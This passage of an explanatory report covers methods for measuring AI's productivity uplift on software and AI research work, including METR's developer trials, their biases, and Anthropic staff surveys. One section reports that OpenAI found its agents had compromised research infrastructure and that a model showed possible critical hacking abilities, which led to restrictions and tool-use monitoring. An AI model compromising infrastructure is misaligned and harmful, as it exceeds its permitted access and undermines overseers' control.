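METR tried to fill this gap in early 2025 with a trial that it described as part of a top priority, tracking how much AI tools might accelerate AI research (METR, 2025). *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for speed because that might have encouraged them to cut corners or split up their tasks.

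Each developer listed work that their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split large jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the list was made before the flip, developers could not seem more productive by dividing the same work into more tasks, as they could if productivity were measured by counting pull requests.

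When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands, and briefly trained them to use it. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. When the coin flip ruled out AI, they could use search engines but not generative AI tools.

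Developers wrote down how long they actively worked on each task, first up to submitting the pull request and then on any changes that reviewers asked for, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. Most also recorded their screens, so Becker and colleagues could check the self-reported times. On the tasks with recordings, the estimated slowdown from AI was 24% based on reported times and 25% based on the lengths of the recordings.

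The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40%. A task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, which is a task speedup of 0.84.

Becker and colleagues got this figure from a regression, a method of fitting a formula to data:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + u

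T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The last term, u, is the part of each task's time that the rest of the formula can't explain. The researchers chose the values of a, b and d that best fit the 246 tasks. b then measures the difference in time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast. Because the formula uses logarithms, this difference is proportional, so an extra 6 minutes on a half-hour task counts the same as an extra 48 minutes on a four-hour one. The change in time is exp(b) − 1, so a b of 0.174 means a 19% increase in time.

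The forecasts matter because, by chance, slightly harder tasks were assigned to the AI group. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives a slowdown of 34%. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so AI couldn't have influenced them.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the 246 tasks came from only 16 people. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also accounted for chance in which developers took part. A quarter of the developers seem to have worked faster with AI. The study is therefore modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and stronger evidence that it didn't speed them up by much.

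The table puts the trials on one scale, where 1 means AI made no difference. Three rows compare times and one compares numbers of pull requests.

| Trial | What the researchers randomized | What they measured | Speedup with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Time on one set task | 2.3 | 1.3 to 9 |
| Cui and colleagues | Access for 4,867 employees | Pull requests per week | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
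| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Time on one set task | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Becker and colleagues | 246 tasks by 16 developers | Time on real tasks | 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.98 |

### What the developers believed

Before each task, the developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time, by 24% on average. After the study, they still thought it had saved them 20%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, and 34 economists predicted savings of 39% while 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%, even though METR had described the trial to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy.

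A 20% time saving is a speedup of 1.25, but the measured speedup was 0.84. The developers therefore overestimated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.5 on work they had just done. This is a serious problem for surveys, which ask staff the same kind of question.

Dividing everyone's estimate by 1.5 would not solve the problem, because nobody knows beforehand whether a given group will overestimate or underestimate the speedup. The freelancers in the web server trial underestimated it, guessing that Copilot had improved their productivity by 35% when it had cut their time by 56%.

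The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. But they were too optimistic about nearly all the tasks.

This optimism may also partly explain the slowdown. Developers were allowed but not required to use AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

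### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the screen recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed, including the optimism, and evidence against six. The evidence for the other ten was mixed or missing. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so this sorting is suggestive at best.

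AI probably had less to offer because the developers were experts. They were slower with AI on familiar kinds of tasks than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who worked on a specialized part of a project, said there was no way the agent could do better than them.

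The projects were also large and old, and much of what the developers knew about them was not written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change. Another knew that a strange-looking line had to stay to keep older software working, and found such knowledge very hard to convey to a model.

AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters read every line AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work by hand.

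In 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, that is about 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this evidently didn't save enough time to make up for the time AI added. The recordings overrepresent shorter tasks, so the exact shares may differ for other tasks.

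One participant is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, the maintainer completed 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed, in about 31 hours of recorded work.

When the maintainer asked the agent to write many similar tests, it kept ignoring conventions that were plain from the neighboring files. With a carefully refined prompt, it would write three or four good tests and then go badly wrong, so the maintainer had to restart the session. The models also struggled with web standards, the documents that define how browsers must behave. One kept trying to add a constant that isn't in the current standard, because older parts of the standard had similar constants.

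The maintainer expected a performance problem to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours with AI. Some tasks without AI also ran over, and others took much less time than expected, so the maintainer trusted the average over 246 tasks more than any single one. Working with AI was sometimes more fun, because getting the agent to do a repetitive job without help became a kind of game. The maintainer didn't think AI made the work faster, and saw in hindsight how a slower way of working could feel like a speedup.

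Other developers may have accepted working more slowly because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Others said it made no difference to their effort, and Becker and colleagues could not settle the question.

### Skill, selection and other disputed explanations

Many readers suspected that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) argued that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning them. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI.

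Later information weakened this last piece of evidence. A second developer told METR after publication that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the most experienced group lowers its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to about zero.

Other evidence also counts against lack of skill as a simple explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Willison that some earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience with their tools than these developers had. Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial can't measure their effect.

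Rush also pointed out that more practice with AI would complicate the comparison, because programmers who use AI all the time may get worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speedup partly because the developers had become slower without AI. The right baseline for an organization could be how fast its developers now work without AI, or how fast they would work if they had never had it, and the two can give different estimates of the speedup.

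The selection of developers may also have biased the result. People who rely heavily on AI may not want to give it up on half of their tasks, which would leave a trial with those who benefit least. No one raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterward that giving up AI would put them off taking part again. METR (2026) judged its later trial unreliable because so many developers declined to work without AI.

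Several other explanations remain possible:

- Some developers said that taking part in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was useful. Those who reported using it as they normally would were also slower with AI, though by less.
- Developers may have done more work than planned when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more.
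- The tasks were shorter and perhaps better defined than the developers' usual work. Clear tasks suit AI, but they also suit experts.
- Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so they may have saved one kind for when they were tired.
- Cursor normally uses a model rather sparingly. Running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best might have worked better.

Becker and colleagues were more confident in ruling out faults in how they ran the trial. Developers rarely broke the rules, with AI use appearing in only three of 54 recordings of tasks without AI. Switching to an unfamiliar editor didn't cause the slowdown either, since developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were 24% slower with AI. The slowdown also didn't depend on unfinished tasks, since it was 21% among developers who finished all of theirs.

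About 12% of the pull requests had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so the researchers had to guess how long any later changes would take. Even when they assumed an extra hour for each unreviewed task done without AI and no extra time for those done with AI, they found that AI made the developers 14% slower.

### How far the results reach

The 16 developers in METR's trial were experts working on mature code with high standards, so the trial does not show that AI slows down programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The gains in the earlier trials don't contradict the slowdown, because those trials involved different people, code and tasks.

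The result also reflects the AI tools of early 2025. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March, before the release of Claude Opus 4, and newer agents can do much longer tasks. METR already had early signs at the time that an agent working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Becker and colleagues thought better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same code.

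The warning about evidence has held up better. In early 2025, benchmarks, experts and users all pointed to a speedup, but a careful measurement found none. Today's users may be right that AI speeds them up, but their confidence is not enough to show it.

A trial like this measures how much AI speeds up individual tasks, which is only the first step in estimating how much it speeds up an organization. At the invented laboratory, where coding takes half of the week, even the speedup of 2.3 from the web server trial would raise researcher uplift to only 1.4 under Amdahl's law. METR's trial doesn't cover even all of the coding work, since its tasks left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code. It also didn't count the time that reviewers spent on the developers' pull requests, so if AI saved an author an hour but added two hours to a colleague's review, the measured time would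 still fall.

Timing tasks one by one can also miss gains. The jsdom maintainer worked on one task at a time in the trial, but thought the best hope for the future was to run many agents in parallel. Suppose a developer used to do five one-hour tasks in five hours and now supervises five agents at once, with each task taking two hours from start to finish. Each task takes twice as long, but the developer finishes all five in two hours and gets 2.5 times as much done per hour.

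## Why task-by-task trials broke down, and larger units to randomize

Many developers already worked this way when METR ran its second trial, which began in August 2025. METR wanted to know whether newer tools had changed the slowdown it had measured early that year. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February 2026 and explained why it did not trust them.

Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, but it paid them $50 an hour, a third of the original rate.

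The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect. The original 16 developers had taken 19% longer with AI, but six of them did not return, so part of the change may come from which developers returned.

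Based mainly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of the winter's work, is more definite and describes a "material acceleration", though it also calls the trial method unreliable. The wide intervals fit the more cautious account better.

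### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose 100 developers consider joining a trial, and AI would save 60 of them 10% of their time and the other 40 50%. If all of them join, the average saving is 26%, but if 30 of the 40 who benefit most refuse, the average among the remaining 70 is about 16%. Randomizing tasks doesn't fix this, because most of the people who would have raised the average aren't in the trial. METR thinks the lower pay made refusals more common, but that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

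Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Six take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other four take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 92 hours by hand and 18.8 with AI, a speedup of 4.9. If the developer submits only the six small tasks, METR would measure a speedup of 1.11, which is correct for those tasks but doesn't apply to the rest of the developer's work.

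Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had ruled out AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. Suppose four tasks look alike but take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours without AI, an average of 4, and AI would cut the average to 3. If the developer gives up on the longest task when working without AI, the average without AI falls to 2 hours, and a true saving of 25% looks like a 50% slowdown. METR's method of comparing tasks with similar forecasts can't correct this, because nobody foresaw which task would be long.

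All three problems lower the estimate, so METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which would limit the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest AI users, and people at AI companies may resemble them more than they resemble the volunteers who stayed.

Other changes are harder to interpret. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Some also chose tasks that suited agents, so saving ten hours might not mean they produced ten hours' worth of extra value.

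### Timing work that overlaps

Developers who used agents often did something else while they waited, and some told METR it was hard to say how long a task had taken.

Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. A developer gives it to an agent at nine o'clock, and the agent finishes at eleven. Meanwhile, the developer does another job by hand that normally takes an hour and a half. Answering the agent's questions adds 20 minutes, and getting back into the job after the interruptions adds another ten, so both jobs finish at eleven.

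If the developer records the time from start to finish, the agent's task took two hours, the same as without AI, and the speedup is 1. If they record only the 20 minutes they spent on it, the speedup is 6. The correct speedup is 4, because without the task they would have finished the other job half an hour earlier, at half past ten. If the other job is also in the trial, as a task without AI, the ten lost minutes make working without AI look slower than it is. So overlapping work, unlike the missing tasks, can make the estimate either too high or too low.

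### An outside look at the same data

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's released data to see whether AI helped more with some tasks than others. TFD estimated that AI cut task times by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers made those forecasts before the random assignment, so they seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. That makes it more plausible that the tasks they held back were ones with large savings.

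TFD also estimated a 25% saving for the developer who gained the most. To get a rough sense of the bias, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. This gave a saving of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25.

This is not a correction, and TFD says it isn't a best guess either. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate confidence intervals. The method also can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample. If the missing work includes many jobs that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, the true saving is far above 20%.

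### How one person's AI use changes a colleague's output

METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could bring back some of the missing developers and tasks. Its list of research notes up to mid-November 2026 includes no new developer trial, though it publishes its main results separately.

Even with perfect participation, a randomized trial would have trouble measuring AI's effect on a whole organization, because it assumes that giving AI to one person doesn't affect anyone else's results. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it happens all the time among colleagues who share code, reviewers and computers.

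Suppose ten programmers each work 40 hours a week. Writing a pull request takes three hours and reviewing one takes an hour, and they share the reviewing equally, so each writes ten and reviews ten. Five of them, chosen at random, then get agents that cut the writing time to two hours. Everyone then has more to review and less time to write. The five with agents finish 14.1 pull requests a week and the others finish 9.4, so the agents appear to raise output by 50%. But if all ten get agents, each finishes only 13.3, a gain of 33%. The trial overstates the gain because the programmers without agents do part of the reviewing for those who have them.

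A company can relieve this bottleneck by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 its engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but that is a coarse measure of quality.

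Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra reviewing affected their other work, and 62% agreed that code review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring. If junior staff learn less as a result, the harm could appear years later in work that nobody connects with AI.

Interference through computers can be larger still. At the invented laboratory, each researcher sets up three experiments a week without agents and five with them, and the cluster can run 360 a week. If a random half of the 100 researchers get agents, the laboratory sets up 400 experiments. If the cluster runs nine-tenths of each group's experiments, the researchers with agents finish 225 and the others finish 135, down from 150. Comparing the groups gives a gain of 67%, but giving everyone agents would raise the laboratory's output by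 only 20%, from 300 experiments to 360.

Shared code can make the measured speedup too small. If a researcher uses an agent to build a faster testing tool and everyone adopts it, colleagues without agents speed up too. The difference between the groups shrinks even though the organization has gained more.

### Randomizing teams

One remedy is to give AI to whole teams. If teammates review each other's code, the comparison between teams includes the time spent on extra reviewing. Cui and colleagues used this design for part of their trials. At Microsoft, they randomized half of the teams as whole teams and the other half person by person. At the unnamed manufacturer, they randomized only by team. The groups at Microsoft stayed separate for seven months, according to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan.

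Randomizing teams costs precision, because people on the same team tend to have similar results. The usual adjustment divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a team and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between teams. With 100 researchers in teams of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the laboratory learns about as much as it would from 36 unrelated people. Cui and colleagues had thousands of developers and still got a wide confidence interval, and an AI company with a few hundred researchers would have much less to work with.

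A laboratory running such a trial would also have to withhold its best tools from some of its researchers. If agents raise each researcher's output by a factor of 1.7, taking them away from half of the invented laboratory for 13 weeks would reduce its output by about 455 researcher-weeks of work at the pace before AI, or almost nine researcher-years. Volunteers can refuse to give up the tools. METR expects that assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would stop people from holding back tasks but deter even more people from taking part.

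Teams also still share a cluster and much of their code. Randomizing teams removes interference within each team, but not the competition for computers in the laboratory example.

### Staggered access

A company can instead give everyone AI but choose the order at random, using the teams that are still waiting as the comparison. The unnamed manufacturer did this over two months, with some teams getting Copilot up to six weeks before others. No team has to wait long, but this leaves little time to detect a difference.

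A six-week comparison may be too short. After three months of using AI, developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were producing about 1.5 times as many pull requests as their earlier output would suggest, and after nine months about twice as many. A six-week comparison would miss most of that growth.

In the study by He and colleagues, developers chose when to start using AI, so the order of adoption was not random. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore measured how each developer's output changed after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This works only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as those colleagues.

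The estimated gain depended heavily on the method. In the simplest analysis, adoption raised a developer's output by 42%. Comparing developers only within the same calendar month lowered the figure to 22%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two methods understate the gain because they treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. Their preferred estimate, which lets the gain grow with use, reaches 46% by April 2026.

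A random order would solve the problem of eager early adopters. It would not remove interference through the review queue, because developers who had adopted AI shared that queue with those who hadn't.

### Switching AI on and off for everyone

When interference reaches the whole organization, only time is left to randomize. In a switchback experiment, everyone has AI in some periods and nobody has it in others, in a random order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes companies switching a whole city at once, because testing a change on some of its customers would affect the rest. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) discusses switchbacks for online marketplaces, where two groups in an experiment can take resources from each other, as researchers with and without agents do when they compete for the same computers.

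Switching causes carryover, in which one period affects the next. Suppose the laboratory produces 100 units of work a week without agents and 150 with them, but produces 125 in the first week after each switch because it is still using up, or building up, half-finished work. If it switches every two weeks, it averages 137.5 in the periods with agents and 112.5 in those without, for an apparent gain of 22% instead of 50%. Discarding the first week after each switch gives the right answer but leaves only half of the data.

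*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, with carryover, the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods. If researchers discard the data just after each switch, it takes only a little more than four times as many.

A laboratory that switched every month would have only 12 periods a year. Carryover would also last much longer than a week, because a tool that agents wrote in March still works in April and an idea can take months to reach a finished model. Running the experiment longer doesn't fix this, because a switchback assumes that the organization stays roughly the same throughout, and agents change every few months.

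### When OpenAI restricted its own models

Companies sometimes withdraw a model for their own reasons, which can look like a natural experiment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, which was still unreleased. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened to the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

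On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It then restored the service with tighter rules and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

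Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI infers that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models the new rules did not cover, and says staff described doing this.

The researchers still had AI after losing Astra, so treating the week as an experiment would compare Astra only with the next best use of the same computers. The figures also record which models the computers were training, not how much help researchers got from agents or how much research they finished. A laboratory could keep its cluster just as busy with less promising work, so steady figures would not be evidence that losing Astra hardly mattered.

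The timing was not random either, and other things changed along with access. From 20 July to 6 August, most Astra-class computing went to testing safety and security fixes, so the weeks before the August rules were not a normal baseline. On 7 August, OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and that monitoring uses a meaningful amount of computing power. Nobody can separate the effect of losing a model from the effects of the new monitoring, the tighter security and the disruption of moving work around.

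### Fixed sets of tasks

Another approach is to have people do a standard set of tasks instead of their real work. Researchers choose the tasks, so developers can't hold any back, and extra features and low-value projects don't distort the comparison because everyone does the same work.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour each would cost about $10,000. Using experts in fields such as AI research could cost ten times as much. Each task needs a new engineer each time it is used, because someone who has already seen it will be faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that people's skills differ between rounds, which makes results hard to compare over time.

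The main difficulty is again measuring how long tasks take without AI, since few people will now do them by hand. Old records, such as the human times behind METR's time horizons, cover tasks that are less typical of current work and that agents can now often finish alone. A trial can avoid this by comparing a new model with the previous one. Researchers could then multiply the gains from successive models to estimate the total. But developers train each new model on the kind of work people had just been paying for, so the test tasks would probably be the ones that improve the most. Fixed tasks also leave out colleagues, review queues and clusters, so they measure only task speedup.

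### Estimating time saved from agent transcripts

Coding agents leave transcripts of everything they do, which researchers can use to estimate time savings without asking anyone to work by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff using Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026.

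Amy Deng had one AI model summarize each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. The estimates left out failed attempts and the work of setting up agents. To measure how long the work took with AI, she counted the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once however many agents were running. This handles overlapping work better than timing each task, but it misses longer stretches that someone spends reading an agent's code without typing.

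The ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the person with the lowest, 2.1, ran barely more than one. The person with the highest ratio wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for an hour or more, and often had more than ten sessions open. Deng can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings, but she concludes that trials like METR's, in which developers do one task at a time, may understate what AI can do.

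Deng checked the AI's estimates against 34 that colleagues had made. The AI's were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, and mostly higher. When she asked several colleagues how much faster they had worked on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than those estimated from the transcripts. She treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The ratios also cover only the hours spent with Claude Code, and the rest of the day may not go any faster.

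Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read 7,524 merged pull requests and estimated how long each would have taken by hand. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% comes from only 101 working days, and the share was around 1% for the rest of 2025, so almost all of the rise came in 2026. The models ranked the pull requests similarly, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

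Even perfect estimates of how long tasks would take without AI would overstate the gain, because people with agents do tasks they would never have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For one person in Deng's study, they made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) compares three ways of calculating uplift. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still spends half the day on each, but now writes four pull requests instead of 0.8. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. If the value of the work is the square root of (documents × pull requests), value rises by a factor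 of 2.24.

The true gain lies between the other two figures, and transcripts can only give the higher one. The gap between the two figures grows as agents make some tasks take almost no time. METR notes that this ordering depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each kind of work and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in its first trial did not know this.

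## Asking staff how much faster they are

A survey avoids many of these problems by asking the people who do the work to make the comparison. Nobody has to give up AI, and respondents can account for planning, reviewing and everything else that a timed task leaves out. But they have to compare a real week with an imagined one without AI, and small changes in the question change what they imagine.

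### How a question becomes a number

To find out how much its agents help, the invented laboratory has to choose which staff to ask, because the heaviest users will probably report larger speedups than everyone else. It also has to specify whether it is asking about particular tasks or the whole job. A researcher whose coding is 10 times as fast may do the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, and could give either number.

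The question also needs a baseline. If last spring's agents tripled a researcher's output and this autumn's multiply it by six, the new agents' uplift is 6 compared with no AI and 2 compared with the old agents. Working without AI is harder to picture. The technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, so a typical respondent had to think back to the summer of 2024.

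The question can also be about speed, volume or value. Before agents, one researcher at the laboratory finished two analyses a week, each taking 20 hours. With agents, an analysis takes eight hours. The researcher now finishes four a week, in 32 hours, and spends the other eight having agents build extras, such as a dashboard for browsing old results, that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The laboratory could ask this person any of these questions:

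- How long would last week's work have taken you without AI? The analyses would have taken 80 hours and the extras 120, so a 40-hour week would have taken 200 hours. The answer is 5.
- How much more do you produce on the projects you would have worked on anyway? The researcher finishes four analyses instead of two, so the answer is 2.
- How much more valuable is your work to your team? The first two analyses settle the most important questions, and the team values them at 10 points each. It values the other two at 2.5 points each and the extras at 1 point in total. The week is worth 26 points instead of 20, so the answer is 1.3.

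All three answers are true. METR thinks value comes closest to what people tracking AI research care about, which is how much more each employee contributes to progress. It is also the hardest of the three to judge.

A researcher who thought only of the old week's two analyses would answer 2.5 to the speed question. METR suspects that staff in Anthropic's surveys have been answering about their new mix of work instead, which gives the higher number.

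### What Anthropic's staff have said

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers to study how Claude was changing their work. The survey took place in August 2025, and Anthropic also held 53 interviews and analyzed usage data from Claude Code, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Staff said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, an uplift of 1.5. A year earlier, the figures were 28% of their work and a 20% gain in productivity, according to *Anthropic Study* (2025).

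Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If they used Claude for 59% of their work, about a sixth of everything they did was work they would not otherwise have done. Most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

Anthropic ran a much smaller survey for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, a November 2025 document that describes the model's tests and risks. Heavy users estimated their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents.

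Such a gap between the median and the mean usually comes from a few very high answers. If five researchers answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1. If all five answers are accurate and the researchers used to be equally productive, their combined output has grown by a factor of 3.1, so the mean is the right figure. If the 8 is a wild guess, the median is safer. METR suggests that a geometric mean, which here is 2.5, might suit answers in which people's errors multiply. With fewer than 20 respondents, one or two answers can largely determine the mean.

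In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Like the question the researcher in the example answered with 2, it had a clear baseline and excluded new work.

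Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases, and it cites METR's evidence that developers can overestimate their gains. But it finds the overall claim plausible, and thinks a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. It described the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, but *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, points out that the survey was about Mythos.

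The highest figures come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff, which METR relayed in its outside assessment of the company. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae says employees in the same polls estimated they could work up to 12 times faster. It isn't clear from these accounts whether 12 was a typical answer or the top of the range, or whether the polls asked about speed or output.

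| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview on projects they would have done anyway | Median about 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Users of Mythos 5 | Productivity compared with no AI | About 6 |
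| October 2026 | Users of the best internal model | Productivity compared with no AI | About 12 |

The reported uplift grew eightfold in 14 months, but the figures are hard to compare because both the respondents and the wording changed. The respondents were first a broad group of staff, then a handful of heavy users, then research teams, then whoever answered a Slack poll about the newest model. The rise from 6 to 12 is the easiest to interpret, since both figures seem to come from similar questions asked only a few months apart.

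METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain differs from the whole company's. The 12 is hard to take literally, since a researcher who did the same mix of work 12 times as fast would finish an old 40-hour week in 3 hours and 20 minutes, including all the reading, meetings and decisions. It is easier to believe that someone now gets through work in a week that would have taken 480 hours by hand, much of which they would never have started.

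Even if the uplift of 12 were right, research effort would be only 3.9 times as large under Greenblatt's weights for labor and compute. If half of progress comes from growing training compute, the models would then improve about 2.5 times as fast. With an uplift of 6, research effort would be 2.7 times as large and the models would improve about 1.8 times as fast. The lower uplift may be the fairer comparison, because staff had mostly used older agents to develop the models that Anthropic finished by October.

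In an assessment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but that the uplift staff reported was "challenging to interpret". The match is loose because other reasonable weights would make the same answers imply a much larger or smaller acceleration.

### METR's survey of technical workers

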